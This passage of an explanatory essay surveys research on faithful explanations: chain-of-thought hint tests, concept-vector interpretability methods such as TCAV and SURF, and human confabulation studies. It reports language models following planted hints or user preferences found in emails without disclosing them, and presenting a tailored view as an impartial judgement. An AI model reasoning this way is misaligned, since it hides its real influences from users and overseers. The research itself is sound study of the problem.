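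Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. But these figures also depend on the grader. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was barely better than chance.

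A model may also acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in the answer that the user sees. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. But answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so some of the difference would arise without any suppression.

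### Does an omission make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, even though any short text has to leave things out. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint. In every setting, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention the hint that had changed the answer.

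They then looked at whether these texts nevertheless played a part in producing the answers. Let x be a question and x_h the same question with a hint. Let c be the reasoning the model writes for x, and c_h the reasoning it writes for x_h, which doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, they calculate two averages over many questions:

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

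indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the question without the hint, followed by reasoning generated with the hint. If the model's answer still shifts towards the hinted option, the hint works at least partly through the written reasoning. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every model on every task.

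This is good evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer. But it doesn't show whether the model defers to professors, because the argument reads as if the model had arrived at it independently. People, too, can argue sincerely for a conclusion without knowing what led them to it.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many reasoning texts for each question. If n of the texts lead to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among k texts is

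1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint and 16 texts, the chance was close to 90% for one model, gemma-3-4b, and below 50% for the other two. They conclude that many of the omissions are a matter of limited space. But if each text has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 texts will include at least one mention 89% of the time, and most users read only one. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra texts made little difference in the small models.

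The model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge was also poor at spotting mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it missed 69% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

*Thought Branches* (2025) reruns the model from different points in its reasoning. This can show whether a hint changes how the model frames the question at the start, affects how it weighs the evidence near the end, or introduces a slight bias that builds up along the way.

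The choice between these views matters for training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning an inserted feature if and only if the feature changed its answer. Zaman and Srivastava worry that a model trained on planted cues will learn to mention that sort of cue without disclosing its other influences more often.

### Preferences found in a user's files

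Hint tests only work on models that follow the hint, and Mayne and colleagues note that newer models do so less often. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses information about the user's own views as the cue. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model learns whether the user is liberal or conservative. It may learn this from the user's message or from a tool, such as a search of the user's email. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

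They also set a stricter standard than mention. The reasoning has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the share that follow it without saying so is

F · (1 − V)

All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Most of them could read the cues well enough, since each of the 11 models tested in a separate check identified the user's side from the cue alone more than 80% of the time.

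Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning never changed the gap between tools and messages by more than 0.07. Asking them to name the source of relevant information narrowed the gap in seven models, but in Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because the model acknowledged cues in the user's message less often.

In each condition, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's preference. Each issue had only two sides, so some answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model had already taken a firm position without the cue, but a model with no firm position could still side with the user for other reasons, and it would then have no tailoring to report. Coincidence alone wouldn't explain why tools made such a large difference, though, since the cue's text was the same in the message and in the tool's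 output.

The results apply directly to models that work through a user's documents. Such a model may follow a preference it found in an email but present its conclusion as an impartial judgement in its written reasoning.

### What the influence leaves open

If editing a question changes the model's answer, the edited feature or something that changed with it affected the answer, but this doesn't show how the model represented that feature. GPT-4o stopped answering "undetermined" when the bake sale question no longer described the men as rich or low-income. It may have given its original answer because it was reasoning about wealth, because it responds that way to any social label, or because it recognised the question as the kind developers use to test for bias.

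More edits to the question can distinguish some of these possibilities. If GPT-4o were just as cautious when one man was called left-handed and the other right-handed, wealth would not be the relevant concept. But sometimes two concepts predict the same answer to every edited question, as the "lizard" and "zyrpluk" rules did on the tested cases. Researchers then need questions for which the concepts predict different answers, or evidence from the network's activations.

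## Can looking inside a network show which concept it used?

An image network processes a photo in layers of units, or neurons. Each unit passes a number, its activation, to the next layer. A layer's activations for a photo are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The units aren't labelled with concepts, so a researcher who wants to know whether a network recognised a zebra by its stripes first has to find out how the layer represents stripes in that space.

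*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method for looking inside a network to see which concept it used, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). Adebayo and colleagues included TCAV in their study of planted cues. The method has five steps.

1. Researchers collect photos that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photos.
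2. They run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. They fit a linear boundary that separates the striped photos from the random ones as well as possible.
4. They take the vector v of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side. This is the concept activation vector.
5. For each photo of a zebra, they calculate how fast the network's zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of v.

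If a stands for a photo's activations and h(a) for the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from them, the rate in the last step is

S = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how much the score changes per unit of change in each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two units. The activations of the striped photos average (4, 5), and those of the random photos average (1, 1). The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the random average from the striped one, which gives (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table applies v to four zebra photos. Their gradients differ because the later layers are not linear.

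| Zebra photo | Gradient | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Second | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Third | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With the first vector, S is positive for three of the four photos, so the TCAV score is 0.75. If the researcher draws other random photos, with an average of (0, 2), the difference becomes (4, 3), the vector becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the score rises to 1 (last column), although the network and the zebra photos have not changed.

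Kim and colleagues found that, in two widely used networks, red mattered for fire engines, stripes mattered for zebras, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". For dumbbells, they needed only 30 photos per concept from a search engine to identify arms as the most important of the concepts they tried.

### Comparing with random photos

Any two sets of photos produce a vector, including two random sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photos each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They use 0.5 because a random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so random vectors score 0.5 on average. A single random vector can still score very high. If every zebra photo had the gradient (2, 1), nearly every vector would score 0 or 1, and half of the random ones would score 1.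 In one network, dots at first seemed important for zebras at some layers, but the repeated runs eliminated that result.

A concept can pass this test even if its effect is slight. If the scores of 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is significantly different from 0.5. The score also doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score on every photo gets the maximum score of 1.

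Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under some technical assumptions that the variance in the vector due to the random photos falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of those photos. Their experiments on images, text and tables matched this result. But the TCAV score doesn't always become more stable as the vector does. When S is at or near zero, as for the third zebra, a tiny change in v can change whether the photo counts toward the score. Averaging over several independent runs helps, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

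More runs will not resolve disagreements between layers. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Elements, a collection of artificial images they created. At every layer, a linear boundary could separate images with a cross from images without one more than 93% of the time. Yet the TCAV score implied that a cross made the class "solid red squares" more likely at one layer and less likely at the next. Such complete disagreement was uncommon, occurring in 5.5% of the cases in Elements and 2.1% in a network trained on ordinary photos. The researchers suspect that different layers represent different components of the same concept. They recommend testing several layers, which at least reveals the disagreement.

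### Other photos, other explanations

Researchers also have to choose the photos, often called probe images, that define the concept. Few collections have labels for objects and parts, so most researchers use the same ones. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much this choice matters. They explained one network, which sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, twice with each of three methods, once using images from a collection called ADE20k and once using images from another called Pascal.

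The first method looks for a weighted sum of labelled objects that predicts the network's output. With the ADE20k dataset, it explained "hockey arena" using grandstand, goal and ice rink, among other objects. With Pascal, it used plaything and road. The Pascal explanation of "corn field" included a dog. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences like this cause the conflicting results.

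They also computed concept activation vectors for the same 32 concepts from each collection. The cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept such as "ceiling" would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction and 0 if they were at right angles. The average over the 32 concepts was only about 0.08, even though each vector separated images with the concept from images without it fairly well within its own collection. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same two sets of points, and which one the researcher gets depends on the images used.

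Ramaswamy and colleagues also point out that an explanation such as "bedroom, because of the bed" makes sense only if the network can recognise beds. They compared how well a classifier could learn the concepts in such explanations with how well the network had learned the scenes. They used average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with a concept above those without it, and adjusted it for how common each concept is.

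| | Median score for concepts | Median score for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and parts, used to explain scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird features, used to explain species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

One method explained "bathroom" by five concepts, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilet, 18.8% for shower, 12.6% for countertop, 11.1% for bathtub and 9.6% for screen door. The researchers conclude that the network can't be relying on such concepts, and that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn.

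The comparison favours the classes somewhat. All the scene network's layers were trained to recognise scenes, while only a linear classifier, on top of a network trained for something else, was trained to recognise the concepts. But results were similar with features from a network trained on scenes, and a concept that a linear classifier can't find in those features is a poor candidate for a method that represents concepts as directions. A network might still recognise bathrooms well using a rough indicator of a shower, such as shiny tiles, but if that indicator is often wrong about showers, "shower" would be the wrong name for it.

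These explanations did not help people much either. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to predict which of four scenes the network would choose. Those given explanations with eight concepts were right 64.8% of the time, while those who saw only ten example images per scene were right 60.0% of the time and needed less time per image.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Newer methods search the activations for recurring directions, for example by grouping similar activations, so they don't need labelled probe images. They then show people the image patches that best match each direction. They explain a class with a short list of these directions, each weighted by importance. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) tests whether such a list is enough to reproduce the network's output.

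Their test needs a surrogate, which is a rule for getting from the explanation back to an output. For class i, it multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by the concept's weight and adds up the results:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · pᵢₖ

Here pᵢₖ is the strength of the k-th concept on the list for class i, and αᵢₖ is its weight. The surrogate has no adjustable parameters, and a reader of the explanation could in principle do the same sum. Kumar and Ahuja call their method Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. They use "faithfulness" to mean that the surrogate's outputs agree with the network's. This is behavioural match, except that the surrogate starts from the network's activations instead of the image.

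They measure agreement in two ways. One is the average difference between the class scores. The other first converts the scores into probabilities. If pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and p̂ᵢ the surrogate's, the distance for one image is

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 when the two put all their probability on different classes.

Kumar and Ahuja find two kinds of problems with earlier measures, many of which delete the concepts an explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse the network performs. It is unclear what counts as deleting a concept, since setting an activation to zero may leave part of the concept in place or damage others. Deletion can also produce activations that no real image would, and the network's response to those reveals little about how it normally works.

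Other measures use a surrogate that is too complicated: it reconstructs the network's activations from the concepts, then runs the network's own final layer on them. One such surrogate has about a million trainable parameters of its own, so its results depend on its training as well as on the explanation. The earlier surrogates also leave out the importance weights, and the earlier metrics evaluate only the predicted or correct class.

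To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations, whose relative quality they knew, for a network that sorts photos of objects into about a hundred categories. The first was perfect because it copied the network's final layer. The second kept that layer's directions but replaced the weights with random ones, and in the third the directions and weights were both random. A good measure should rate the first perfect, the second worse, and the third worst.

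The measure with the trained surrogate failed badly. Its surrogate matched the network's class for 9% of images when the explanation was perfect and for 97.6% when everything was random. The other earlier measure gave the second explanation a perfect score because it ignores weights. SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, although the last two had nearly the same probability distance (0.862 and 0.883).

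They then tested seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Source of the explanation | Distance between probabilities | Same top class as the network | Rank correlation over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
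| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| Random directions and weights | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Measured by the probability distance, three of the seven methods do about as badly as random explanations. The best is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful. In a separate test on faces, the ages calculated from the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed by an average of 3.67 years from the network's own estimates, which differed by an average of 5.14 years from people's true ages.

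The table can also support a milder verdict, because five of the seven methods nearly always reproduce the label, which is what most users want explained. The probability distance can be large just because an explanation gets the scale of the scores wrong. Suppose a network with 100 classes gives the winning class a score of 8 and all the others 0. A surrogate that halves every score ranks the classes in the same order, but the winner's probability falls from 0.97 to 0.36, a distance of 0.61. But scale can't be the whole problem, because it doesn't affect the rank correlations, and these are low too. The explanations largely fail to account for how the network ranks the classes it didn't choose.

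Kumar and Ahuja think the results are poor partly because most of the methods look for the concepts of a class only in images of that class. Concepts found in photos of cabs may explain why the network classifies a cab as a cab, but the test also uses them to work out the cab score of a zebra. An explanation of why the network chose "cab" over "bus" needs to get the score for "bus" right, though a defender of the methods could say they were never meant to score images of other classes.

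A perfect score wouldn't show which concepts the network used, either. The final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of activations. Suppose the weights for "cab" are (3, 4), so the score is 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second. One explanation lists two concepts, (1, 0) with weight 3 and (0, 1) with weight 4. Another lists a single concept, (0.6, 0.8), with weight 5. Both give exactly the network's score for every image. If the first unit responds to wheels and the second to yellow paint, one explanation is "wheels and yellow paint" and the other is something like "taxi". The perfect explanation that Kumar and Ahuja built for their check uses one direction per class, like the second explanation here, and a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

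SURF also applies only to the final layer, where the network's remaining computation is a simple sum. Extending it to earlier layers, where a concept passes through further non-linear steps before reaching the output, is still an open problem.

### Decoded or used

Researchers say that stripes can be decoded at a layer when a linear classifier can tell from that layer's activations whether a photo shows stripes. The network may still not use that information. Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to hooves, and the next layer multiplies the stripe unit's output by zero. A classifier could still detect stripes from the first layer's activations, but they would have no effect on the label. Similarly, the hospital tag on the X-ray was present in the image, but the model did not use it.

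TCAV is meant to go further than decoding, because the derivative depends on the layers that follow. It can still mislead when two concepts have similar vectors. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which triangles were the only red shapes. For the class "striped triangles", red got a high TCAV score, as did stripes and triangles. The network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red. They attribute red's high score to the similarity between the vectors for red and for triangle.

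The argument is inconclusive. Perfect accuracy shows that the network can recognise striped triangles that aren't red. But in these images anything red and striped is a striped triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence without ever making a mistake because of it. Testing the network on an image with a red striped square would be better, and so would changing its activations directly.

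To make such a change, a researcher runs a photo through the network up to one layer, alters the activations along v, and lets the remaining layers finish the job. If the label or its score changes, that direction had an influence. Take a striped photo with activations (4, 5), the vector (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, and a class score equal to twice the first activation plus the second, which comes to 13. The photo's component along v is

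4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 6.4

Setting this component to 0 changes the activations to (0.16, −0.12) and the score to 0.2. In many networks a unit can't have a negative activation, so the later layers would never receive the second number from a real photo. Setting the component to 1.4 instead, the average for the random photos, gives activations of (1, 1) and a score of 3. Both versions show that the direction matters, but they give different estimates of how much, which is Kumar and Ahuja's complaint about deletion. Replacing a value with a typical one keeps the activations closer to what the network normally processes. A useful control is a change of the same size in an unrelated direction, which should have less effect.

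The derivative in TCAV corresponds to a very small change of this kind, so it can miss a concept that a larger change would detect. If a network's zebra score is already at its maximum because the animal has both stripes and a mane, weakening the stripes a little doesn't change the score, and S is zero. Larger changes along such vectors can affect what a model does. For instance, Wenkmann and Garreau mention work in which researchers add these vectors to a language model's activations to change the sentiment of its text.

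Kim and colleagues checked TCAV against a case where they had good evidence of what the network used. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The captions were always correct for one network and wrong to varying degrees for the others. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the vehicle or from the word "cab". They then tested the networks on photos without captions, where a network's accuracy should hold up only if it used the rest of the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, whether a network relied on the picture or the caption depended on how reliable its captions had been. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Heat maps of influential pixels were much less useful. The 50 people who studied them identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time,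 when guessing would give 50%.

This is good evidence for TCAV, but a picture and a caption are easy to tell apart. It is harder to separate red from triangle in images where the two usually occur together.

### Descriptions of neurons and reports by the model

The same distinction applies when researchers describe a single neuron in words, such as "detects snow, and so favours wolf". They can test the description on inputs, by checking whether it predicts which new images activate the neuron. They can also test it by intervention, raising or lowering the neuron's activation and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. This description would fail the intervention test if the neuron responded only to snow but had no effect on the label "wolf", and it would fail the input test if the neuron raised the score for "wolf" but responded to any pale ground.

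Ramaswamy and colleagues show that the result of the first kind of test can depend heavily on the image collection used. Their third method, NetDissect, names a neuron after the labelled concept that activates it most. They named 123 neurons of the scene network once with each image collection, and 60 got very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was named a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The name from one collection usually scored below the method's own threshold on the other, which suggests that the two names were not usually both right, even though a neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

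Interventions can also test how well a language model reports its own internal states, an ability that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* sets out to train. If researchers add the vector for a concept such as snow to the activations and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, they know what a correct report would mention, which they don't know in advance for ordinary reports. Some trials must leave the activations alone, to show how often the model reports something unusual when no vector was added. Researchers must also rule out that the vector simply makes the model more likely to write "snow", as it would in an answer about the weather. A report is better evidence if it comes before the model has written any word connected with snow, because the model can't have inferred the state from its own text.

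### Where the names come from

All these methods depend on the photos used to define a concept, and better mathematics won't remove that weakness. A direction in activation space is a list of numbers, and researchers name it "stripes" because photos of striped things point that way. If the photos have something else in common, the name is wrong. Someone who collects photos of snow to test the husky classifier may collect only pictures with a pale lower half. The vector would then stand for pale ground, TCAV would correctly show that it influences the label "wolf", and the researcher would report that the classifier uses snow. Researchers who look inside the network therefore still have to argue about what photos show, but about the photos that define the concept instead of the photo of the husky.

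Kim and colleagues made a vector from photos of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties that executives wear. A researcher who found that this "CEO" vector influenced a label couldn't tell whether the network was responding to executives or to their clothes, because the vector mixes the two.

The results also depend on which photos without the concept are used for comparison. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made vectors for signs dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. With random photos for comparison, the linear classifiers were right 50–65% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With photos in which the sign was absent, they were right 60–75% of the time. But the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should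 have been opposites, now came out slightly similar. The researchers suspect this is because both vectors were made by comparison with the same photos. Both may have largely represented the presence of visible vessels.

Nicolson and colleagues decided that the TCAV scores for the medical signs could not be interpreted, because they had no confidence that the vectors stood for the signs. The scores still looked convincing, since the irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, whichever photos served as the comparison. Someone who saw only the scores would have taken them as evidence that the network reasoned like a doctor.

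Intervening on a network's activations can rule out explanations that fit all the same labels. Suppose two classifiers are trained on photos in which every wolf has pointed ears and snow behind it, and every dog has neither. One classifier relies on snow and the other on ears, so they agree on every photo. If a researcher takes a wolf photo and sets the activations along the snow vector to their average for dogs, the first classifier changes its label and the second doesn't. The snow vector may actually represent pale ground, but the result still shows that the second classifier doesn't depend on it.

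A counterfactual photo of a wolf on grass would also distinguish those two classifiers. But interventions can also block one route from the input to the answer and leave another open. GPT-4o stopped answering "undetermined" when the bake sale question no longer mentioned wealth, perhaps because it no longer recognised the question as a test for bias. With access to a model's activations, researchers could remove wealth from the question but hold the vector for "this is a bias test" at its original value. If the model went back to "undetermined", recognising the test would be part of the explanation. Rewording the question can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of recognising a test as cleanly, because any new wording may change both.

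This works only if the researcher has a vector for one concept that doesn't also represent the other. In another version of Elements, red and triangle always occurred together, and Nicolson and colleagues found that their vectors were nearly identical. Changing the activations along one vector then also changes them along the other, so intervening on these vectors can't show which concept mattered. The network may still distinguish the two concepts. If every example of red is also an example of a triangle, the method will return the same vector for both, whatever the network has learned. To check, the researcher has to show the network one concept without the other, for example with a red square.

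## How are people's stated reasons tested, and should machines face the same test?

A researcher who doubts an explanation of a network's output can change the activations and run the network again. No one can do that to a doctor. When a patient asks her why she diagnosed flu, he usually judges her answer by whether it is true and whether it supports the diagnosis.

Suppose it is January, and the doctor has diagnosed flu in every feverish patient for a week. Out of habit, she diagnoses it again before the latest patient has finished describing his symptoms. When he asks why, she says that his fever came on suddenly and his muscles ache. Both statements are true, and both symptoms are good evidence of flu. They are justifying reasons, which are considerations that support a judgement whether or not they led anyone to make it. They aren't her motivating reasons, the considerations she based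 her judgement on, because she had already decided. Her motivating reason may have been that flu was going round. If she acted from pure habit, she may not have had one, since a habit can explain a diagnosis without being something the doctor took into account.

This patient has flu and gets the right treatment. But if the next patient's fever comes from a kidney infection, a doctor who goes by habit will call it flu, while a doctor who goes by the symptoms may not. It therefore helps to know the operative reason, meaning the one the person actually acted on.

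### When a good reason isn't enough

People seldom ask whether a stated reason actually led to the decision, even in court. Judges give reasons partly so that the losing side can appeal. But Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that a judge who has settled on a fair outcome and finds no precedent for it may search the case law until something will serve as a justification. An appeal court can check whether the precedents support the ruling, but it doesn't normally investigate how the judge came to favour it.

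People do test a stated reason when they have grounds to suspect it. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the US Supreme Court set out how a worker can contest an employer's stated reason for rejecting him. Percy Green, a Black mechanic, had taken part in an illegal protest against the company, which gave this as its reason for not rehiring him. The court accepted the reason as legitimate, but Green could still try to show that it was a pretext, for example with evidence that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. The comparison works like a counterfactual input, although two real workers never differ only in race.

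### What makes a reason the one acted on?

Suppose the doctor sends a patient for an X-ray. She wants to rule out pneumonia and also wants her clinic to earn the fee, but she may have ordered the X-ray for only one of these reasons. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what distinguishes acting for a reason from merely having it.

Davidson held that a reason combines a desire, or some other favourable attitude, with a belief that the action would serve it. Either of the doctor's reasons makes her action intelligible, so we can't tell from that alone which one she acted on. In Davidson's view, she acted on the reason that caused her to order the X-ray. He challenged anyone who disagreed to explain in some other way what "because" means in "she ordered it because she wanted to rule out pneumonia".

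Many philosophers then thought that reasons could not be causes. Some argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, while a desire to order an X-ray is defined by the action it supposedly causes. Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, not between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the fire still had a cause. Others argued that causes require laws, and that no strict law predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires. Davidson replied that we can know a brick broke a window without knowing a strict law about bricks and windows. Some law must cover the two events, but it may describe them in different terms.

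Davidson later described a case that his account does not handle. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. A reason has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. Tests that edit a model's input have a similar problem, since an edit can change the answer by an unexpected route, as it may have done in the bake sale question.

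The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had given a different account in *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man moving his arm up and down is asked why, and he says that he is pumping water. He is pumping to fill a house's supply, and he is filling it to poison the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing. Philosophers in her tradition hold that a reason explains an action by showing this order of means and ends, and that the reason need not be an earlier event that caused the action.

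They can answer Davidson's challenge by pointing to what else the doctor does and would do. If she wants to rule out pneumonia, she will read the result promptly, and she would cancel the X-ray if another test settled the question first. If she wants the fee, she has no reason to do either. A follower of Davidson can accept all this as evidence of which reason was the cause, so both sides would recommend much the same test, which is to change the circumstances and watch what the doctor does. They disagree about cases where both reasons would lead to the same conduct in all circumstances. Davidson can say that there is still a fact about which reason moved her, whereas a philosopher who locates the reason entirely in the pattern of her conduct has to deny that there is one.

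### Four identical pairs of stockings

Psychologists have tested people's stated reasons by varying the circumstances in experiments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when interviewers asked directly whether it might have had an effect.

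Nisbett and Wilson list knit, weave and sheerness as examples of plausible reasons for liking stockings. Such a reason could be true of the chosen pair, but it would be equally true of the other three, so it can't explain why someone preferred that pair.

They found the effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with a smell. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani describe both a middle bias and a right bias in such choices in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, so the right-hand advantage may not be general. The argument depends only on position having affected the shoppers' choices here.

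People also cite influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

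Results for groups don't show which individuals were mistaken. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, learning a related pair doubled the frequency of the target word, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pair as their reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio:

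(students who reported an influence) / (students whom the pair influenced)

They estimated the lower number by comparing students who had learned the pair with students who hadn't. Suppose each group has 40 students, and 8 of those who learned the pair name Tide, compared with 4 of those who didn't. The pair then probably influenced 4 students, but no one can tell which 4. The other 4 would have named Tide anyway, and "My mother uses Tide" may fully explain their choice. Similarly, some of the shoppers who denied that position had affected them were probably right.

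The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, many more students reported one than the word pair had probably affected. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked about their reasons judge what would plausibly have caused a response like theirs, rather than consulting a memory of the process. They report that people who had only read descriptions of the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants claimed. If participants had special access to their own minds, their reports should have differed from outsiders' guesses. Mayne and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped one model's explanations for another's, and found a small advantage for the model's own.

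This theory doesn't imply that people are usually wrong. A driver who says she stopped because the light changed is applying a common rule about traffic, and she is probably right. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although most of their predictions about which factors would matter failed. They concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also acknowledge that their studies can't rule out that people could sometimes report such processes accurately, since they didn't coach anyone in introspection or interrupt a decision in progress.

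*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection, arguing that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may hold off choosing until they have seen all the goods, which would favour the last pair they inspect. Perhaps that pair really did look sheerer to them. In that case, "it looked sheerer" correctly reports the motivating reason, and the shopper is ignorant only of why it looked that way. On Davidson's account, her reason would be operative, because position would have affected her choice through that impression. The hints that Zaman and Srivastava planted likewise worked partly through the reasoning that a model wrote. The stockings study can't settle whether position affected choices through such an impression, since it didn't measure how the stockings looked to people before they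 chose.

### Swapped photographs

In a later experiment, people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photos of women and had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. On six trials, the experimenter asked them to look at their chosen photo again and explain the choice. On three of these, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photo they had rejected.

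Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. In the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had actually rejected. Some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Such a reason is true of the photo in the participant's hand, but it can't have led them to choose the other photo. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue the work of Nisbett and Wilson.

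The experiment improves on the stockings study because each error can be traced to a particular person and trial. It shows that someone can give a sincere and fluent reason without having acted on it. It doesn't show that participants had no reasons for their original choices, or that they would have reported those reasons wrongly, because they explained the swapped photo instead of the one they had picked. The choices also had no consequences, and few people would overlook a swap when the choice mattered to them, such as which house to buy.

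Petitmengin, Remillieux and their colleagues repeated the experiment in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps, far more than without it. The failures in the original experiment therefore don't show the limit of what people can know about their choices. But noticing a swap requires only remembering the face. A participant might remember which woman she had chosen and still be wrong about why, and the interview may have helped mainly by fixing the photo in her memory.

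### The argument for a single standard

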